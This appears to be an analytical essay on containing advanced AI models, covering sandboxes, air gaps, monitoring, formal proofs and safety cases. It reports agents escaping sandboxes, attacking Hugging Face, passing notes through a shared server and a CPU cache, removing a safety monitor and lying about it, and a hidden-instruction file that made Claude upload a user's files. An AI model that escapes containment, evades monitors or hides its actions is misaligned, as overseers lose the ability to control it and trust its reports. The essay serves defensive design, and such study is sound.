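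Even OpenAI's case included ordinary mistakes. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises its security team for ignoring what a colleague had seen in May and acting only when the server crashed. He adds that the team then rebuilt the server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been publicly known for weeks. Agents later used a publicly known flaw of this kind to take over one of OpenAI's machines. Green warns that the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

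The evidence that agents have outgrown sandboxes comes mainly from what happened at OpenAI. Its agents discovered flaws that nobody had reported, so even a perfectly maintained server would have had them, and the agents found a new way out within days of the repair. The tester who ran GPT 5.6-Cyber in a virtual machine reached a similar conclusion about off-the-shelf products. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as a significant loss of control and stresses that the agents also took over much of OpenAI's own computing, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

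Many of the people commenting have something to sell. Aviatrix, which published a summary of the AISI incident, and Sophos, whose Rafe Pilling called OpenAI's sandbox insufficient, are both security vendors. Such companies can profit from either explanation, since one creates demand for better configuration and the other for new kinds of protection. The laboratories also have interests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. In July, Anthropic compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's. Its later assessment is more credible on this point because it made the company's models look worse.

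Configuration is enough to explain the Irregular and AISI cases. The agents used connections that were already open, which is not evidence that the sandboxes were too weak. The cases do show that developers can no longer rely on agents to leave an open connection alone, as many evaluators had implicitly done. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

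The escape at OpenAI is harder to classify. The company could have prevented it by configuring the environment differently, and after the attack it removed the package server. But the original design was conventional, with separate sandboxes, no direct internet access and an internal source of software. It would probably have held an agent that could exploit only known flaws. An agent that can find new flaws might escape through any internet-connected server it can reach. Whether the environment was badly configured therefore depends on how capable an agent OpenAI should have planned for, and by 27 June the company had direct evidence that it had underestimated its agents.

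Monitoring might have compensated for the weak point. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its present system, which checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert in June.

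Closing every connection can make the test less accurate. An agent that can't download tools may perform worse than a human attacker who can, which is why AISI left the internet on. The evaluators could install a fixed set of tools beforehand, but they would have to guess what the agent might need, and a poor guess would make the agent look less capable than it is.

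## Where extreme hypotheticals stop helping system designers

AISI gave its test agents internet access because a human attacker would have it too. The people who designed the sealed room and the encrypted computer didn't have to make a choice like that. They could remove every connection because the AI in both designs works on a narrow task with whatever it has at the start. Most people who build AI systems want the AI to use other people's websites, files and programs, so a thought experiment about a perfect box leaves most of their design undecided.

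### A box with a job to do

In September 2026 an OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously on X that almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to simply disconnect its models from the internet. The engineer explained that training uses many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

A month later OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models offline after all. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, where agents still have browsers, coding environments and other tools. It now considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The commenters were largely right about what was possible, but they had left out the hard part, building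 a substitute for the web. This is a good argument for starting from a completely sealed box, because a designer who begins with no connections has to justify each one they add, and may find that some exist only out of habit.

A cached copy of the web doesn't help a product meant to act in the world. An agent that books train tickets, for example, has to reach the railway's website. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements, each of which gives up something different.

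| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What it can reach | What the arrangement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The user's files, though it can change only those in the workspace | Users have to judge technical commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | A folder the user chooses and approved internet addresses | A slower start, and less visibility for security staff |

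Anthropic first ran the whole Claude Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so that no program outside could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that decides what to do next outside, where it can still answer the user and help find the fault. Any code that this part executes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic thinks the change reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network. Designers would not learn about this choice from a thought experiment, because an imagined virtual machine always starts.

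The isolation also kept customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. When customers asked why, Anthropic could offer only logs to read afterwards. Christiano's encrypted computer has the same drawback in an extreme form, since its operators can't even tell whether the AI has given up.

### Faulty parts and tired users

Hypotheticals about a perfectly sealed AI assume that every barrier works as designed. OpenAI already had an offline environment on 20 September, when a model got out of it through a DNS misconfiguration. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reprints the company's statement acknowledging this.

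At Anthropic, the standard parts of the sandboxes, which other people had been attacking for years, held up, but the parts the company had built itself failed. Claude Cowork can contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. Someone outside the company showed that a file with hidden instructions could get Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. It now treats approving an address as permitting every service at that address, and it rejects requests that carry someone else's credentials.

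Users were less careful than one would assume in a thought experiment. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or went online, and users approved roughly 93% of these requests. The more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. A gatekeeper in the AI-box games spends two hours on a single decision, but an AI doesn't need a brilliant argument to get past a user who clicks "allow" out of habit. Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox in which Claude could work without asking, which reduced the number of requests by 84%.

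Many people run AI coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of these agents and found that only 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, while 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the extra security wasn't worth the effort. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, having to set up all their tools again, and moving files in and out.

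Prasakis calls the survey informal. He recruited people through his professional network, a startup community and his university, and he was designing his own sandbox. Some respondents may have had a sandbox built into their agent without counting it. But a third of all respondents worked in security, and they presumably use sandboxes more than most people do.

A designer who thinks only about a sandbox's strength will overlook how many people install it. Suppose one sandbox stops 99% of harmful actions but only 10% of users install it, while another stops 90% and 60% of users install it. If all users face the same risk, the stronger sandbox prevents about 10% of the harm and the weaker one 54%.

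Assuming perfect isolation, as Christiano did, is reasonable for studying an argument, but it can distract from more ordinary failures. In September the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown warned on a podcast that even an air gap might not be enough, because one computer can run its processor hot and a computer beside it can detect the temperature change. Dellinger (2026) replied in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right* that the research Brown seemed to have in mind used computers no more than 40 centimetres apart, both already infected with malware. They exchanged 1 to 8 bits an hour. At that rate a 500-character message would take between three weeks and five and a half months, although a ten-character password would take only 10 to 80 hours.

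Dellinger mainly criticized OpenAI for not turning on chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out, for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Brown said on the same podcast that the monitoring would have stopped the agents immediately. That may be too confident, since a similar monitor would have missed Anthropic's worst incident, but Dellinger was right that OpenAI should have fixed the lack of monitoring first.

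A month later, strange communication channels seemed less far-fetched. OpenAI asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network, and they did so through the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory. One agent changed the cache's contents and another timed how long data took to load, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. OpenAI has added checks for this to its monitoring, but monitoring can fail too. The same article describes a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. Brown had argued on the podcast that nobody should rely on a single technique.

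### Costs and probabilities

Extreme hypotheticals don't help a designer with a limited budget choose between measures. OpenAI published some of the costs of isolation after the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reports that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. If the price rose in proportion, monitoring would add about $34 to GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 run on AISI's hardest range, far less than encryption would.

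One can write the decision as a simple test. Let *p*₀ be the chance of an escape without a measure, *p*₁ the chance with it, *H* the harm from an escape and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

*C* and *H* may fall on different parties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for one company acting alone.

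Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each have a 2% chance of a serious escape in a year, and that an air gap would reduce it to 0.5%. If one company builds an air gap, it pays the full cost, and the expected number of escapes across all five falls by 15%, from 0.1 to 0.085. If all five build one, the number falls by 75%. Adler's objection is therefore a better argument for a rule that applies to every company than it is against air gaps.

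Designers can also get some probabilities from ordinary products. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model approves or blocks commands. Anthropic found that this model misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent tried something overeager in one task out of 1,000, and a sandbox independently stopped 99% of what the second model missed, an overeager action would get past both in 1.7 tasks per million. The one-in-1,000 and 99% figures are guesses, but a designer can test them and see which improvement would help most.

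Such rates come from models that are mostly trying to help, so they are weak evidence about a model that hides its intentions. And no measured rate could show that a box is adequate when an escape would kill everyone. People who prefer extreme cases are right to raise both points, but the points concern the few systems that could do harm on that scale. A company deciding whether its coding assistant may read a customer's database still needs an estimate of the risk.

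### An AI that can do anything

If a hypothetical AI has unlimited ability by definition, it can't help a designer decide how much isolation is enough, because nothing the designer builds or measures can count as evidence of containment. For example, when a designer puts an air gap around a computer, a critic can answer that the AI will signal through heat. If the designer moves the other computers away, the critic can suggest the power supply. If the designer then switches to batteries, the critic can suppose that the AI knows some physics that we don't. Each safeguard costs the designer money, but the critic can easily think of another objection.

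Cryptographers avoid this problem when they reason about unlimited attackers. They assume that an eavesdropper on a one-time pad has unlimited computing power but doesn't have the pad. The 2^*k* bound on short messages works similarly. A designer can therefore assume that an AI has unlimited intelligence, as long as they don't also assume it has unlimited access.

Some ordinary engineering follows the same principle. Anthropic keeps a Claude Cowork user's login credentials outside the virtual machine, so nobody can steal them from inside it. This holds whether the threat is the model, a careless user or an attacker, though someone might still steal the credentials from where they are stored. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the head of the software company Coder, discusses a public scale that scores each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A part gets 0 if nothing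 enforces the limit, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, and 4 only if the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

Where access can't be cut off completely, designers need to test against an attacker with stated abilities. OpenAI used teams of agents running on its own best hacking models. According to an OpenAI statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, but no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Those qualifications matter because *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also from OpenAI, lists novel paths to the internet among the agents' findings. Still, a containment system can pass or fail this standard, so a designer can use it to decide when to stop adding isolation for this year's models. The designer has to repeat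 the test when better models arrive.

### The usefulness dilemma

The critic who raised unknown physics against the sealed room also suggested that strong boxes are seldom worth building. His remark amounts to this argument:

1. An AI either wants to get out of its box or doesn't.
2. If it doesn't want to get out, the box need not be strong.
3. If it does want to get out, the box is safe only if the AI can't get out, and an AI held that tightly won't be very useful.
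4. Therefore, a strong box is either unnecessary or not very useful.

Present-day AI systems need strong limits on what they can read or send, even if they are willing to stay contained. The Claude model that uploaded a user's files had no plan to escape. It was following instructions hidden in a document. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a filter looking for suspicious instructions would not have detected it. Only a limit on what Claude could read or send would have helped.

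Designers also don't know an AI's aims in advance, and those aims may change with the task, as they did when OpenAI's agents had impossible assignments. A company has to decide how strong the isolation should be before it is sure of a model's aims, because it needs an isolated environment to run the tests that might reveal them.

The third step depends on how capable the AI is and what people want from it. Claude.ai's container gives the model no access to the user's computer, yet people use it to write and run code and to create files. A test environment can be more restrictive, because the testers may need little more than a score and a record of what the model did. For example, they can test whether a model is able to take over a simulated company without letting it do work for a real company.

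The argument covers only boxes where the chance of an attempt or the chance of success is zero. If a model tries to escape in 1% of its runs and 1% of its attempts succeed, 1 run in 10,000 ends in an escape, and a company could accept that rate for many purposes.

This middle ground narrows as AI becomes more capable, so the dilemma is a reasonable warning about a superintelligence that people want to talk to. But in 2026, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the internet and kept training them.

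### The case for air-gapped test sites

In response to the Hugging Face attack, Rafe Pilling of Sophos told IT Brew that such models should be tested "completely air-gapped away from the internet". *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes similar views from Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture and Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl. Sidhu thinks an air gap "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for flaws that let them move from one layer to the next.

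All three work for companies that sell security services or products. An executive at World Wide Technology, which runs a test centre for its customers, told Alspach that the industry needs a safe place to test these models and "that's where we come in". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, had a less dramatic explanation. He told IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" in its evaluations. If he is right, ordinary care might have been enough.

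But the best argument for an air gap is that ordinary care is hard to keep up. A wrong setting can open a connection that software has closed, as happened to OpenAI in September, but it can't open one where there is no cable. This argument is especially strong for tests of hacking ability, because the testers often switch off the model's safeguards, don't yet know how capable it is, and can supply simulated targets. These tests come closest to meeting the assumptions of the extreme hypotheticals.

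An air gap would not protect the scorer from tampering or stop agents at the same site from communicating through a shared processor. It could also make results less realistic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a compromise. After its own incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

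OpenAI's published safeguards also stop short of a physical air gap. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, with network and cloud barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company relies on isolation and monitoring most during training, when it is least sure of a model's aims. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, the company has to rely more on the model's training and other controls.

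Few developers would accept an air gap for all their training, but a small air-gapped site for the most dangerous tests would avoid most of the burden that worried Adler. Several companies could share one, but they would then have to guard against a common-cause failure like the one in Irregular's test environments.

### What the extreme cases are still good for

Extreme cases remain a good way to find forgotten channels. A designer can take one connection at a time and imagine an AI that can use only that connection but uses it perfectly. For Claude Cowork, the designer would ask what such an AI could do if it could contact only Anthropic's own address. One answer is that it could upload files to a stranger's account. The same exercise on OpenAI's package server might have revealed that agents could leave notes there for one another. A human designer can think of both answers by not assuming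 that the AI will use a connection for its intended purpose.

Extreme hypotheticals help set requirements for the most dangerous tests, where a designer can block all access at first and require testers to justify each exception. In August, OpenAI began requiring its strictest safeguards for all work with Astra and all cyber-related work. It stopped every job that did not meet them, and a significant number of those jobs were still on hold.

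Finally, an extreme case can help a company decide what not to run. By the argument from escape, if a model could get out of the strictest box the company can afford, it needn't test any box that is laxer on every channel. Anthropic applied a related test in April 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage if something went wrong and did not release it broadly. Anthropic expects broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as other organisations strengthen their defences and its own safeguards improve.

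## How to argue that a given level of isolation is enough

A company that decides to run a dangerous model should be able to show that its box is good enough. Under the risk-based standard, this means showing that the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is no more than the tolerated harm *T*. The company can't observe the chance of escape, *p*, for a model it has never run, so it has to justify an estimate of *p* using what it can check about the box.

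### Six requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* offers a checklist to start from. It includes "tripwires", which are checks that stop the AI or alert its developers when something looks wrong.

| Requirement | What it should prevent | Does an air gap provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | Internet access, radio signals, reading deleted files left on a disk | Partly |
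| Protect logs and debugging data | The AI altering the records that developers use to study it | No |
| Reliable tripwires | The AI removing the checks or inspecting them in detail | No |
| Reproducibility | A second run with the same inputs giving a different result | No |
| Secure reset | The AI leaving something behind on the hardware, for example in its firmware | No |
| Test isolation | Experiments on the same hardware passing information to each other | No |

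An air gap doesn't control what happens inside the isolated network. OpenAI's agents left notes and key material for one another on a shared internal server, which they could do without the internet. An air gap also wouldn't have stopped the GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor, a kind of tripwire.

The list includes reproducibility because developers need to replay suspicious behaviour to study it. Any randomness therefore has to come from a recorded starting number. An agent on the live web can't meet the reproducibility requirement because websites change between runs, but an agent using a stored copy of the web might.

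In 2016 Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy knew of no software that met all six requirements. They thought engineers could build such software mainly by layering existing tools, none of which was enough alone. For example, writing the AI in a programming language that prevents memory errors removes many flaws, but a program can still corrupt memory by triggering a hardware fault, as researchers had already done from JavaScript, the language that web pages use.

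### Three layers that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose a box has three barriers and each one fails in 5% of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that in 1% of attempts a single fault, such as a wrong network setting, defeats all three barriers at once. The chance becomes:

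0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

Common-cause failures now account for almost all the risk. A fourth independent barrier would reduce the total risk only from 1.012% to 1.001%, while halving the rate of common-cause failures would nearly halve the total. The designer would do better to look for whatever the existing barriers share, such as an administrator's password, than to add another.

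The barriers' 5% failure rates can also have a common cause. A 5% rate may mean that a barrier lets through a random 5% of attempts by any model, or that it always stops 19 models out of 20 and never stops the most capable one. In the second case, if the same model gets through all three barriers, the chance that a randomly chosen model escapes is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 8,000. The designer therefore has to estimate how likely each barrier is to fail against an AI that has already broken the earlier ones. If the three chances are 5%, 30% and 60%, the chance of escape is 0.9%, or about 1 in 111.

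Babcock and colleagues wanted to nest the layers so that an AI could attack an outer one only after breaking those inside it. But some outputs skip layers. For example, an AI can produce a picture that exploits a flaw in a developer's image viewer, and so gain control outside its virtual machine without breaking the virtual machine.

Assuming independence is also tempting because it saves a great deal of testing. If 59 attacks on one barrier all fail, the designer can be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of such attacks. Testing three barriers this way takes 177 attacks. Testing the whole box directly takes about 24,000 attacks without an escape to show that it fails no more than once in 8,000 attempts. A designer who runs only the 177 attacks and claims 1 in 8,000 is assuming, without testing, that the barriers fail independently.

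### A small risk over a million runs

If each run has the same independent chance of escape, *p*, then the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of escape in one run | Expected escapes in a million runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 99 | About 10,100 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 125 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

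A million runs is normal for a large developer, given that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents. At the break-in rate in its first review, about 43 of a million runs would include break-ins. Testing alone could not establish an escape rate as low as 1 in 100 million, because that would take about 300 million runs without an escape.

Real runs aren't independent. A successful agent can leave tools for the next one, as OpenAI's agents did, which makes the risk higher than the formula gives. But a company that notices the first escape can stop the remaining runs. Under OpenAI's rules from August, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should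 pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under such rules, a barrier that an agent always breaks can still be useful if breaking it takes longer than detection and response combined. With OpenAI's targets, the barrier would have to hold for about an hour, if the monitor detects the attack when it starts. In September the monitor detected the breach only after the model had reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, long before they breached Hugging Face. In both cases monitoring would reduce the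 harm, *H*, much more than the chance of escape. The July result is also easier to achieve, because OpenAI built the system after learning how that attack worked.

### Proving what the software will allow

Testers can try only some of the things an AI might do, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them if someone first lists the kinds of action the AI can take. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to the agentic framework, the software that receives a model's requests to use tools and carries them out.

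They define a fixed set of action types that the framework accepts. In the proof, the AI is represented by an empty procedure that can return any action of those types, in any order. The result therefore can't depend on how capable the AI is, how its developers trained it or what it wants. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Write a simplified model of the framework and a safety policy, and prove that no sequence of actions makes the model violate the policy.
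2. Prove that every step of the detailed framework matches a step of the simplified model that starts from the same action.
3. Prove that whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, the matching detailed step obeys it too.
4. Conclude, one step at a time, that no sequence of actions can make the detailed framework violate the policy.

Suppose the policy allows the agent to write files only in one folder. If the agent asks to write anywhere else, the framework blocks the request, even if the agent is a superintelligence.

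Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. They used Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs automatically, and believe theirs is the first proof of this kind for an agentic framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proof. The researchers restricted the information given to those models, because if a model copies the framework's behaviour into the specification, the proof will be correct but will show only that the framework does what it already does.

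The guarantee holds only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the listed actions, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover flaws in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend keeping a sandbox underneath the verified framework. People also have to trust Dafny, the policy, and the match between the events in the proof and real effects.

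Two of the 2026 failures show what these conditions can miss. A proof that OpenAI's agents could send only package requests would have been correct but would not have stopped them, because they attacked the server that handled those requests. A proof would also have confirmed that Claude Cowork followed its policy when it uploaded a user's files to an approved address. The method is most useful for an agent with a few simple actions, where people can read the whole policy and consider each effect. It doesn't cover lies or persuasion, which depend on what the words mean.

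### Comparing sandboxes by measurement

The proof doesn't cover the layers below the sandbox, so a designer needs other evidence about them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code. The products differ in how they separate that code from the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A userspace kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the requests a kernel would normally receive. A container shares the host's kernel.

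The table gives two of their measurements. The first counts the different kinds of request that the sandbox's own software made to the host's kernel during a simple task. The second counts how many of 14 features exploited in past attacks were reachable from inside the sandbox. Lower is better for both.

| Product | Type | Kinds of request | Reachable features, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 5 | 12 |
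| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 | 11 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 33 | 5 |
| daytona | Container | 57 | 11 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their measurements into one score because different operators care about different threats. The table supports that decision, since the product with the best result in the first column has the worst in the second. It gives less support to their claim that the three types of sandbox separate cleanly on every architectural measure, because the container falls between the best and worst microVMs on reachable features. They also caution that an attacker who can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it.

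The most practical finding is that some sandbox products took more than a year to adopt new versions of their underlying engines. The eng, developers typically had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public if researchers had reported it privately first. In May 2026, arrakis still used an engine version it had adopted in February 2025, and the default version for people running e2b on their own servers was 399 days old. A designer who chooses a sandbox for its architecture could still be running software with publicly known flaws.

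The engine inside microsandbox had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no published academic study, and its developers did not run fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore treat the engine's security as unmeasured rather than assuming it is safe.

The study assumes an operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines. It leaves out side channels in the processor and attacks that use unpublished flaws. OpenAI's agents used unpublished flaws to escape in July, and in a later test they communicated through a processor's cache. The comparison can help someone avoid a badly maintained product, but it can't show that any of the five would contain a frontier model.

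### What a score leaves out

The public scale that rates parts of a sandbox from 0 to 4 is called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. According to TechRadar, its developers published it in March 2026 and have scored 26 products. They divide a sandbox into seven layers:

- separation from the host computer
- limits on resources such as memory and time
- access to files
- access to the network
- handling of passwords and keys
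- control over destructive actions
- logging

They also set a minimum score for each threat. For example, a sandbox addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and passwords. A score of 2 means that software enforces the limit and the program inside can't bypass it. When combining several products, the designer takes the highest score at each layer.

This makes vague claims easier to challenge. The opinion article tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public statements but mostly couldn't, because the company had described the separation from the host only as "highly isolated" and had said nothing about files. It did give the network layer a 2. Its low score for passwords is less convincing, because the stolen Hugging Face credentials it cites were exposed online rather than kept in OpenAI's sandbox.

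A score describes how a limit works, not how often it fails or which AI it can stop. A limit that the kernel enforces irreversibly earns a 3 even if the kernel contains a flaw like Copy Fail. Taking the highest score at each layer also assumes that the strongest product covers every route at that layer. The article also points out that no layer covers the response to an escape, such as an automatic shutdown or a password change, and that the logging score doesn't reflect how soon an alert reaches a person. It adds that nearly all the published scores come from product documentation rather than tests.

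### Guillotine

Most sandboxes run on ordinary computers, whose designers did not expect a program to study the machine for a way out. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose *Guillotine*, a hypervisor designed for models that could threaten humanity by accident or malice. A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and controls their access to hardware.

One proposal is to design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage. The main worry is that a rogue AI might examine the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it and use what it learns to take control later. The joint design is meant to reduce what the AI can learn about the machine and to block side channels, including those inside the processor.

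Mickens and colleagues also call for physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes the whole design as air-gapped and enforced by hardware. Physical fail-safes can help with common-cause failures, because a software flaw that defeats both a sandbox and a virtual machine doesn't reconnect an unplugged cable. Moon and Varshney make a similar comparison with a reactor's control rods, which fall under gravity when the active controls fail. A fail-safe that a person or program must trigger still shares the weaknesses of that person or program.

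Guillotine is a proposal, so it has no record of withstanding attacks. It would also require special processors and network cards, which would be a heavy burden for a company that trains models on thousands of standard chips. It might suit a small site for the most dangerous tests, but even there it would not protect against a gatekeeper who acts on the AI's advice.

### Safety cases before training

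Proofs, measurements and fail-safes each support part of the claim that a box is adequate, and a safety case combines them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments for AI in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full case could run to hundreds of pages.

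On 28 September 2026, eight days after a model got out through the DNS misconfiguration, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

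The proposal covers containment, monitoring and training for good behaviour. For containment, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should use checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model in training, to attack their own sandboxes. They should also attack every service the model could touch, including a stored copy of the internet. Those services would have included the package server. Developers should use storage that nobody can overwrite to keep records of what agents did, which would help meet the 2016 requirement to protect logs. The proposal doesn't cover the use of a model after training.

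OpenAI also wants people inside the company to challenge each case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

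The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal but did not think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, the same difficulty Lampson had with lists of channels. He also wanted failed and abandoned escape attempts to count as incidents. This would improve the evidence for a safety case, because attempts are far more common than escapes and show whether a model is trying to get out. The vetoes named in the proposal all belong to senior managers, and he would extend them to the board and technical staff.

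Outsiders have some access to check the argument. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. They can say when OpenAI's redactions affect their conclusions, but thezvi points out that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

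### A short safety case for a test cluster

Suppose a company wants to run a new model 10,000 times on an offline cluster to measure how well it can hack. The company will accept up to $1 million in expected harm from the whole experiment. All figures in this example are invented.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An escape would do at most $10 million of damage | Staff can stop all the runs within an hour of an escape |
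| The model tries to escape in at most 1% of runs | Records of earlier runs, after removing impossible tasks |
| At most 1 in 2,000 attempts by the test attackers succeeds | 6,000 attacks on the complete box, none successful |
| **Weakest premise:** the model is no better at escaping than the test attackers | The attackers were recent checkpoints of the same model |
| The box stays as it was during the tests | Any change to it, or any newly reported flaw, stops the runs |

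The expected number of escapes is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1/2,000, or 0.05. The chance of at least one escape is therefore at most about 5%, the expected harm is at most $500,000, and the box passes. This argument doesn't depend on the barriers failing independently, because the attackers had to get through all of them. If each attack cost $168, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range, the 6,000 attacks needed for this evidence would cost about $1 million.

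The fourth premise is the weakest because the others can't compensate if it is false. If a model better than the test attackers would certainly escape, the company has to be about 95% sure that its model is no better, since even a 6% chance that it is would push the expected harm above $1 million. That confidence is hard to justify, because AISI's forecasters were wrong about which models could solve a range they had built themselves. The model may also improve between the last checkpoint and the test, or checkpoints may hide what they can do. The company could strengthen the premise by giving the attackers advantages that the model won't have, such as the box's source code, a larger computing budget and a human guide.

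The second premise needs care too. In Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. If the company's model tried to escape that often, the company should expect four escapes instead of 0.05.

### Who decides how much risk to tolerate

The company in the example chose its own limit of $1 million. Real developers also choose their own limits, though they mostly state them in words rather than numbers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 forum post, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from models with misaligned goals "to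 acceptable levels".

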